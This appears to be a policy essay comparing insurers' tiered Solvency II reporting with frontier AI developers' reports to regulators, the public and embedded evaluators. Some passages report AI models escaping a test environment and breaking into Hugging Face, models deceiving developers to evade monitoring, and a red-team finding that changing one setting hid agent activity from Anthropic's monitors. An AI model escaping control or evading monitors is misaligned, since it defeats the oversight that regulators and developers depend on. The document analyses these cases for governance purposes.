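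- It is not public.
- Disclosing it is likely to harm the interests of whoever supplied it or of third parties, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system.

The supervisor has to apply this test when someone requests the information, whatever its status was when the company submitted it. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows they are still essential to its own or a third party's commercial position. This rule doesn't apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy.

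The ruling gives people like Baumeister only limited help. If information passes the test, the supervisor can release it only under one of the directive's exceptions. If it fails, the person asking still needs a right of access under national law, because the directive doesn't create one. A country may also choose to protect the whole file. The Court left the German court to apply the test to the Phoenix documents.

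Three months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) held that supervisors may have to disclose even secret information to protect someone's right of defence, or for use in civil or commercial proceedings. National authorities and courts must weigh the competing interests.

In Baumeister, the Court defended secrecy mainly on the practical ground that companies and authorities may share information less smoothly if they don't trust each other to keep it confidential. The further claim that confidentiality makes self-assessments franker is disputable and hard to test, because outsiders can't read the assessments.

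### How far the ruling applies to insurers

The Court's test very probably applies to insurers as well, although the Court wasn't interpreting Solvency II. Article 64 is worded much like the securities rule. It binds the same kinds of people, has the same exception for summaries, and forbids disclosure of "confidential information" without defining it. The Court inferred from that phrase that some information in a supervisor's files is not confidential, and the inference works equally well for insurance. The Court also relied on supervisors' need to exchange information across borders, and insurance supervisors have the same need.

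The two laws aren't identical, though. For example, the securities rule allows confidential information to be disclosed after a bankruptcy only if the proceedings require it, and Article 64 has no such condition. In *Towards a Single Standard of Professional Secrecy*, Smits and Badenhoop (2019) proposed one standard for all financial supervisors, which would be unnecessary if the existing rules already matched. According to the case comment *Handle with Care* (2019), however, the case has implications for how confidential information is treated even outside the financial sector.

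BaFin also supervises insurers. Its internal guidance, *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG* (2020), tells the department that keeps a file to decide what in it is confidential, normally document by document, and suggests keeping an index of the decisions. This could be a lot of work for a large insurer's file, with years of reports and correspondence.

How long the invented insurer's information stays confidential would depend on the item. Its plan to repay the bond in 2029 is confidential in 2028, but not after the repayment appears in its SFCR in 2030. Its assumptions about how many customers will cancel their life policies could stay sensitive for much longer, because a life policy can last forty years. If someone asked for them in 2034, the insurer could try to show that it still uses them to set prices.

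Embarrassing information may also be protected, because the Court's test covers harm to a company's interests in general, not just trade secrets. In the earlier example of 40,000 underpaid claims, if an affected customer asked the supervisor about the error, the insurer could argue that disclosure would damage its business.

### The American ORSA summary report

American states keep the whole ORSA report confidential by statute, so their officials don't have to decide whether each page should be confidential. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators, writes model laws for states to adopt, including one under which insurers file an ORSA summary report with their state regulator. More than a dozen NAIC model laws, including this one, generally follow a 1999 confidentiality template, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Data Security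 Model Law (#668) FAQs*.

Arkansas's version of the law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, treats the summary report and related documents as proprietary and containing trade secrets. Nobody can obtain them through a freedom of information request or a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence), or use them as evidence in a private lawsuit. A request for the ORSA report from an American investor in Baumeister's position would therefore fail.

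North Carolina extends the protection to copies held by the NAIC or outside consultants. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 58-10-735*, an insurer that gives a document to the state's insurance commissioner also keeps any existing legal privilege over it. Without that rule, a company might withhold its lawyers' advice for fear that sharing it would let an opponent in court demand it.

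Many smaller American insurers don't have to file the report. Arkansas, whose thresholds are also on Counsel Stack, exempts an insurer with less than $500 million in annual premiums if its group has less than $1 billion. If the insurer is below its limit but the group is not, the insurer must file, and the summary report must cover every insurer in the group. Under Solvency II, even a small and non-complex undertaking has to do an ORSA at least every two years and report the results.

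The American approach is more predictable for insurers, who know before they write the report that the whole document is protected, but it also protects harmless passages. The EU test could allow their release, but only if somebody sorts through the file and national law gives the public access.

### Board approval and supervisory review

Under Article 55 of the Directive, an insurer can't publish its SFCR until its board has approved it. Article 35(5) also requires the board to approve a written policy for keeping the information sent to the supervisor appropriate, according to the *Solvency II consolidated text* (2024), a working copy by the Dutch insurers' association, the Verbond van Verzekeraars. The board should also have discussed the ORSA. Directors who approve the public report are therefore in a good position to notice if it contradicts what the company has told its supervisor.

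Board approval is a limited check because directors may prefer the more flattering version. The supervisor doesn't have that motive, and it receives all the reports. Under the supervisory review process in Article 36, it must regularly review how each insurer meets the rules on governance, technical provisions, capital, investments and own funds. It must also assess the insurer's risks and the insurer's own ability to assess them. The supervisor sets the frequency and depth of these reviews according to the insurer's size and complexity.

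Supervisors use the reports to carry out this review. Under Article 35(4), the information an insurer submits must be complete in all material respects, comparable, and consistent over time. Suppose the invented insurer left its dependence on one reinsurer out of its SFCR without permission, while its ORSA report showed that this reinsurer owed it €120 million out of €150 million. Only a reader with both reports, such as a supervisor, could spot the omission.

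The supervisor can then require the insurer to remedy weaknesses found in the review (Article 36) and take any necessary measures against the insurer or members of its board (Article 34). It can also order extra stress tests, inspect the insurer's offices, investigate outsourced work, demand information from the insurer's auditors and actuaries, and go to court if necessary. All this depends on someone reading the reports side by side, and the British regulator's experience with the RSR suggests that busy supervisors don't always do so.

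### The audit of the public balance sheet

EU law doesn't yet require an audit of the SFCR, although some countries do. The new Article 51a adds a requirement from 30 January 2027. Reports on 2026 still follow the old rules, so the first audits under Article 51a should cover balance sheets for the end of 2027.

Only the balance sheet in the SFCR needs an audit. Small and non-complex undertakings and captives are exempt, but a country can remove the exemption or extend the audit to other parts of the SFCR. The auditor must normally be a statutory auditor or an audit firm. Registered actuaries may continue to audit technical provisions in countries that already allow it, if they follow binding standards on quality and independence.

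The balance sheet is a sensible place to start because it includes the technical provisions, where a small percentage error can wipe out a lot of capital. But it doesn't include the SCR. For the invented insurer, the auditor would check most of what goes into the €480 million of own funds but not the €300 million SCR, which is the denominator of the 160% coverage ratio. If the correct SCR were €330 million, the true ratio would be 145%, and the auditor could still approve the balance sheet.

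The Directive doesn't require an audit of the RSR, the ORSA supervisory report or the templates that go only to the supervisor, and the option to extend the audit covers only the SFCR. The documents that outsiders can't read are therefore the least audited. This makes some sense, because the supervisor, unlike the public, can question the insurer directly. An ORSA also consists largely of judgments about the future, which would be hard for an auditor to verify.

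The auditor still helps the supervisor indirectly. The insurer must send the supervisor a separate report on the nature and results of the audit. Under Article 72, auditors must also promptly tell the supervisor about anything they find that is liable to cause a serious breach of the rules or put the insurer below its capital requirements. An auditor who found, while checking the balance sheet, that the SCR was badly wrong could not ignore it.

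### What supervisors have found

The clearest numbers come from EIOPA's 2020 review of how authorities decide how often insurers must submit the regular supervisory report, so they are of little use for judging the quality of what insurers write. EIOPA recommended actions to authorities in 26 countries, according to FIN, so most of those reviewed evidently had something to fix. Four of the actions were country-specific. EIOPA gave the authorities until 2022 to correct the shortcomings.

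In June 2017 EIOPA published its findings on the content of the first years' ORSAs, which the Irish law firm William Fry summarised in *EIOPA Publishes Supervisory Assessment of the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*. Most insurers had made good progress, but EIOPA wanted boards to be more involved, and insurers to consider a wider range of risks and improve their stress tests. It also found that insurers relied too much on the standard formula. In slides for a forum of Irish actuaries, Zweimueller (2018) of EIOPA added that insurers didn't always include all potential risks, and that their analysis often had no link to the business model or to management's strategic decisions.

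Comparing documents won't necessarily reveal that an insurer relies too much on the standard formula. If the invented insurer had simply adopted the formula's result as its own estimate, it would have reported a need of €300 million instead of €360 million. Its SFCR, RSR and ORSA report would all have shown a ratio of 160%, and all would have left out the government bond risk. To catch this, a supervisor has to know the business well enough to doubt the figure even when the documents agree.

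Climate analysis has a similar problem across companies. EIOPA set out what it expected from climate scenarios in the ORSA in April 2021. Four years later, EIOPA's *Public statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change scenarios in the ORSA* (2025) still listed quality, consistency and comparability among the challenges. The two long-term scenarios required by the new Article 45a may help a little. But for the hotter one, two insurers can assume the same 3°C of warming and make very different assumptions about floods, house prices and how quickly they can raise premiums. If one reports a loss of €20 million and the other €80 million, the supervisor can't tell from the totals which is more exposed.

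## What frontier AI developers already report, and to whom

Frontier AI developers also describe their risks to more than one audience, but no single law links their reports the way Solvency II links those of insurers. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI sends confidential reports to the European Commission under an EU code of practice and publishes others under a California law. From January 2027, it will also have duties in New York and Illinois. Developers publish some information voluntarily, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a few outside evaluators access to internal material.

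### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main documents that developers of systemic-risk models should write: a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Model Report for each model.

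Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and can show in other ways that they do. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

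The Code's legal force is therefore indirect, but it increased on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU has postponed some of the Act's other rules, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay doesn't directly affect these powers.

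In the framework, the developer describes how it assesses and limits the risks from its models. It defines levels of risk, lists the safeguards each level requires and explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level it has reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days after the developer approves it. The same deadline applies to updates, which must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

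At least once a year, the developer must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them. A supervisor would probably want to read this assessment more than any other document. But the Code's rule on notifying the AI Office mentions only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

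The Model Report is much more detailed. The developer must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, and say what would make that justification fail. It reports all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results itself. It describes its safeguards and their limitations. It outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ.

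The developer must give the AI Office access to this report by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact only what national security laws require. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report with the main justification. After that, it updates the report when something undermines the justification. It also updates the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a better one is less than a month away.

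The public gets less. Developers publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The condition is loose enough that a developer could argue that the AI Office has everything it needs and that publishing a summary would not reduce any risk.

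### How Brussels checks the reports

The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. It can also request further information, such as a detailed description of a model's architecture, which signatories must keep ready for at least ten years after release. According to Sorainen (2026), the Commission adopted procedural rules in July 2026 for testing models itself, including through APIs.

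The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

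A well-run reporting system should already have supplied some of those answers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new powers. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cyberattack by its model. OpenAI may have met that deadline without Benifei knowing, because a member of parliament wouldn't normally see a confidential report. But the Commission was asking basic questions about incidents four months later, so whatever it had received evidently wasn't enough.

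The Commission's new enforcement team has only 38 members, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

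### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and, unlike the Code, is binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

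A large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk on its website and follow it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime without real human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

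The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report includes basic information, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers' reports also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators.

Neither of these public documents contains much about models that a company uses only internally, but developers use their best models to write code and do research long before anyone else can buy them. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

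SB 53 doesn't list what such a summary should cover, so one company could send California two pages and another fifty. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the EU's Code, which requires the Model Report to describe internal use but doesn't specify what to disclose about it. The Office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know their contents, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office must review incident reports from developers but has no equivalent duty to review these summaries.

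SB 53 doesn't empower the Office to test models or inspect companies. The Attorney General enforces the law and can sue a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, misleading people about its risks, or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Employees may be a more important check, because they probably know better than any official whether a summary is honest. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General.

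### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Charnock and colleagues also list New York among the places that require private reports on internal use. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

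In New York, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the department that supervises the state's insurers. The office opened registration in November, and the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Such a department has long experience of keeping companies' reports secret, presumably more than California's Office of Emergency Services, a disaster agency.

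Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

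As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have changed any of these duties. New York is setting up an enforcement unit, which would be unlikely if it had. The federal government could still change them, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. California's Office can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, provided the federal one is at least as strict.

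### Incidents and their deadlines

The EU's Code and the state laws all require reports of serious incidents, but they define them differently. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody gets hurt. Under the Code, a signatory has five days from learning of the theft to tell the AI Office. In California the theft would not be a "critical safety incident", because the definition covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. New York's definition has the same condition, judging by Bot Mutiny's account. State officials might therefore first learn of such a dangerous theft from the news.

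If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, the developer must report it to all three authorities. New York allows 72 hours, the EU ten days and California 15 days, although California requires a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's shortest deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

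California requires developers to report one type of event even if it harms nobody. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on an incident that caused harm.

The public learns little from these reports. California and New York exempt them from public records requests. From January 2027, California's Office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, much like the summaries that insurance supervisors may publish. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved, or the Office may have to disclose too little for the report to be useful. Reporting is less developed in most other countries. Zeng and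 Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### System cards, risk reports and evaluators inside the companies

Developers were publishing system cards before any of these laws applied. A system card describes a model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. A developer in California can now include the transparency report that the law requires in its system card. Anything beyond the required summaries is still voluntary.

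Companies also disclose scattered facts about internal use. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic has said that its staff became on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the general public. Each company chooses which facts to disclose, so they can't be compared across companies. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI also published an account in July 2026 of how its safety work matches the EU's Code.

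Some voluntary reports come with outside review. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it gave internal documents to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. In a separate exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. He found several weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about and so could not have disclosed in a public report.

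The arrangements became more formal in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

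Like a bank examiner, METR works inside Anthropic and reads its files, but its access depends on Anthropic's consent. An examiner represents an authority that can order changes, and the bank can't choose a different one.

Sorted by audience, the main documents are:

| Audience | Document | When it is due | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework (California; New York from 2027) | In California, yearly review, and 30 days to publish a material change | The Attorney General can sue |
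| Public | Transparency report, often in a system card (California; New York from 2027) | In California, by the model's release | The Attorney General can sue |
| Public | Summaries of the EU framework and Model Report | No fixed date | The AI Office has the full versions |
| AI Office | Full framework | Five business days after approval | Requests for information, fines |
| AI Office | Full Model Report | By the model's release, then updates | Requests for information, model testing, fines |
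| AI Office | Incident reports | Two to 15 days | Requests for information, fines |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Staff can report violations |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports | 15 days | The Office must review them |
| New York's Department of Financial Services (from 2027) | Incident reports | 72 hours | The Attorney General's new unit |
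| Chosen evaluators | Internal material | By agreement | The evaluators' own published findings |

### Changes that developers do not announce

A published framework is a company's promise about how it will behave, and the company can rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how much of this rewriting developers disclose.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. The study traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the threshold that triggers a test or the consequence of failing it. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of the change.

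xAI published no account of its changes in any of its four pairs. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts missed 118 of them entirely. For another 134 they only pointed in the general direction, for instance by saying that some procedural commitments had changed without saying which or how. This gives two rates:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{118 + 134}{392} = 64\% \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{118}{392} = 30\%$$

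The study's main figure is 64%, but 30% fits the word "silent" better, because a reader who knows that procedural commitments have changed can look for the changes. Even 30% is high for documents that regulators and the public use to hold companies to their commitments.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated something. On the strict measure, when developers had published an account, they left 70% of these changes unannounced, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs. Deliberate concealment could explain it, but so could staff preferring to describe their new ideas rather than the ones they dropped, and Zhu doesn't claim to know which.

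Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold partly by whether AI could double the 2020–2024 rate of research progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had sharpened its definitions. When Anthropic moved from version 2.2 of its framework to 3.0, it explained at length why it was loosening some commitments but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. That revision made 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account omitted 27 of them even on the lenient measure.

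The best remedy in the data was a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic published these for five of its seven revisions, but not for that revision. Zhu checked one marked-up copy in full and found that it showed all five material changes. Anthropic's accompanying prose accounts omitted or unclearly described two of them.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. AI models from Anthropic did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements, so no second person coded anything. The checkers often disagreed about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. But two other models coded a sample and got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from the study's own codes for that sample, so the broad result doesn't depend on one coder's judgment. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment makes a bigger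 difference, lowering the strict rate from 64% to 49%.

California's rule that developers must justify material changes doesn't seem to have helped so far. The strict rate was 60% in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, but eight pairs are too few to show a trend. A company can honestly justify changing its framework without listing what it changed. The EU's changelog has a similar weakness, but the AI Office can compare the two unredacted versions itself.

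### Counterparts in insurance

Some of these documents resemble the insurance reports fairly closely:

| Insurance document | Closest AI document | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SFCR, part for professionals | Published framework and system card | No common measure of safety |
| SFCR, part for policyholders | None | |
| RSR | EU Model Report | Covers one model, while the RSR covers the whole company |
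| ORSA supervisory report | Model Report's justification of the risks; California's internal-use summaries | No official requirement to compare the result with |
| Quantitative templates | None | |
| Audit of the SFCR balance sheet | Illinois's audit from 2028 | No balance sheet to audit |

The Model Report is the nearest thing to Solvency II's confidential regular supervisory report (RSR). It goes to one authority in full, contains plans as well as results, and is the basis for a shorter public version. In some ways it is better than the RSR. A supervisor may wait three years for a full RSR, while the AI Office gets a report with every major release. The Model Report also includes random samples from each test, which have no equivalent in the RSR and let the AI Office see some of the evidence behind the developer's conclusions.

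But the RSR describes the company to its supervisor, including internal audit findings, board pay and financial plans, none of which a developer has to put in a Model Report. If a developer were running short of money and cutting its safety team, the AI Office might not find out from the developer's regular reports.

The lack of templates is related to the lack of a common measure. A supervisor can compare an insurer's own estimate of its capital needs with the SCR, which rests on rules common to all insurers. AI developers have only their own estimates. Each sets its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable, so the meaning of a statement that a model is within acceptable limits depends on the company's framework. If the company changes the framework without saying so, the same statement can mean something different.

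Frontier developers also don't write a five-page, plain-language report for the people who might be harmed. A system card can be very technical, and its readers are mostly researchers, journalists and competitors. An insurer knows who its policyholders are, but a developer can't easily identify everyone its model could harm, because they may include people who have never used it.

### Where withheld material goes

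An insurer needs its supervisor's permission to leave required information out of its public report, and must include that information in its confidential report to the supervisor. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires AI developers to get permission before leaving information out of what they publish, and whether an authority sees the omitted information depends on the jurisdiction.

A developer might cut a page from its published report because the page describes how users could bypass the model's safeguards against questions about biological weapons. If the developer has signed the Code, the AI Office should still have the page, since the full Model Report must describe the limitations of those safeguards. The Code doesn't require the public summary to mention the cut.

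In California, a developer can redact a required document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows. It must also keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone. The Attorney General could presumably demand the original in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue.

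A Californian developer may not need to redact anything, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary leaves things out by definition. Leaving material out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to explain the omission to readers, and the redaction rule does not require it to keep the material. Insurers can also leave many things out of the public report without telling readers, but they must report most of those things to the supervisor.

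The two systems overlap because the same companies operate in both places. Information missing from a company's report in California may well be in the AI Office's files in Brussels, but the office has to keep those files confidential, so this doesn't help California's officials much. Sharing is at an early stage even among American states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators.

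METR's staff inside Anthropic might also see the page, and could then judge whether the company had a good reason to remove it. If they thought it didn't, they could say so publicly, subject to Anthropic's right to redact. They couldn't order the company to publish the page or fix the safeguard.

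## Whether frontier AI reporting could copy the layers

Lawmakers who wanted AI developers to report as insurers do could copy the documents, the rules for which facts go in each, or the supervisor that receives them, without copying all three. A country could require a confidential self-assessment and a public report without specifying what belongs in either. It could also keep today's documents and adopt only the insurance rule that a company needs permission to leave a required fact out of its public report. Creating a supervisor would cost the most, but confidential reports do little good if nobody with the power to act reads them.

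### Earlier proposals

Since at least 2024, researchers have suggested giving different audiences different amounts of information about AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers tell only governments how they train their models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contributed their own, but not to the general public.

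*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends that policy should often put publication first, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. It adds that disclosure only to an agency or a certified auditor may be right in some cases. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill.

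In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues applied the idea to models that companies use internally. They drew up a list of questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The public would get high-level answers, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. But for now they would let each company decide which answers to publish, whereas insurance law gives insurers much less choice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, offered a single format for reports on internal use that would suit California, New York and the EU's Code.

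Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows more directly from financial regulation by adapting the Basel III banking rules. Those rules include standard public disclosures, which banks also call Pillar 3. No published proposal seems to base AI reporting on Solvency II or the ORSA, so nobody has had a chance to criticise the comparison made here in print.

### The argument for copying

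The argument has five premises:

1. Developers know things about their risks that outsiders can't work out for themselves.
2. Authorities, professionals and the general public can use different amounts of detail.
3. Publishing some of the detail would do harm.
4. An authority exists that can receive the confidential part, protect it, understand it and act on it.
5. Someone can check the different reports against each other.

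If all these conditions hold, it makes sense for a developer to give an authority a full account and the public a shorter one, with fixed rules about what each contains. Insurance meets the conditions fairly well. For AI, the conditions about a capable authority and about checking are doubtful.

### What developers know

Companies have sometimes known about the dangers of their products long before the public did. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain or speculative. AI developers have a similar advantage, since they see what their models do inside the company and test them before anyone else can use them.

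A sceptic could reply that developers don't understand their own systems well enough for their reports to be worth much. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring gives some support to this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity. But METR could find such flaws only because it had access to Anthropic's systems. Outsiders couldn't have found them from public information, so the premise still holds. The example does show that a self-assessment needs an outsider to test it.

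A harder problem, which Kolt and colleagues warn about, is that some developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose the results. Insurance law deals with this by requiring insurers to carry out the assessment, and by not turning their own estimate into a capital requirement.

AI lawmakers could copy the first half of that by prescribing a minimum set of tests. The second half is harder to copy. An insurer that discovers a new risk often has enough capital to carry on while it talks to its supervisor, but a test might show that an AI model is too dangerous to release at all. A regulator that promised never to act on bad results would be useless, but it could promise not to fine a developer for finding a problem and reserve penalties for hiding or ignoring one.

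### Who could use the detail

AI reports have professional readers too, including researchers, outside evaluators and businesses that build products on a model. Competitors are another audience, one with no real counterpart in insurance. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so those companies need to know about it, whereas an insurer has no reason to tell its rivals about its bond holdings.

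Kolt and colleagues would share a description of what went wrong but leave out the model's design, training methods and data. Their rule that only contributors receive information gives companies a reason to take part. The rule seems too strict for urgent warnings, because the users of a company that refuses to take part are also at risk.

Journalists and academics can't notice problems in a report that only officials may read, which is a reason to put publication first and an objection to layers. The SFCR partly answers this objection, because both of its parts are public. An AI developer could likewise publish a technical report with a five-page summary, and send the authority only what would be harmful to publish.

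### Detail that does harm

On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of five large banks for a private briefing on Claude Mythos Preview, as Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* recounts. The model could find hidden software flaws faster than any existing tool or human team, and Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public. The banks needed to know what it could do, but publishing a list of unfixed flaws would have helped criminals.

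The case for secrecy is stronger for AI developers than for insurers, because a developer's secrets may protect people with no connection to the company, while an insurer's mostly protect the insurer. Publishing some figures could also do harm indirectly. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a developer announced a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, competitors might feel they had to do the same.

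The trouble is that "dangerous to publish" is a convenient label for anything embarrassing. Lawmakers would need rules that separate the two, and the proposals contain some good candidates:

- General information about a risk can be public, but a specific weakness should go first to the people who can fix it (Bommasani and colleagues).
- A developer loses little by publishing something its competitors already know (from the same report).
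- Methods for training a model to behave well rarely reveal specific weaknesses, whereas the details of filters and monitoring systems can (Charnock and colleagues).
- A company may remove sensitive information from an outside evaluator's report, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable (Charnock, Williams and colleagues).

None of these is as precise as the lists in the Delegated Regulation, but together they would let an official reject some bad excuses for withholding information. For instance, a company couldn't keep its failure rate secret just because the method that caused the failures is dangerous.

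### An authority that can use the reports

Kolt and colleagues write that a government body receiving such reports needs good information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The EU's AI Office has considerable legal authority but few staff. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks the legal authority as well as the staff.

Bank supervision gives an idea of the staff required. According to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the US Federal Reserve in 2014 had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in total. The Commission's new AI enforcement team has 38. By the essay's count, only three to six American companies are at the frontier of AI, so a government could afford a similar team for each. Teams of 20 for six companies would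 take 120 people.

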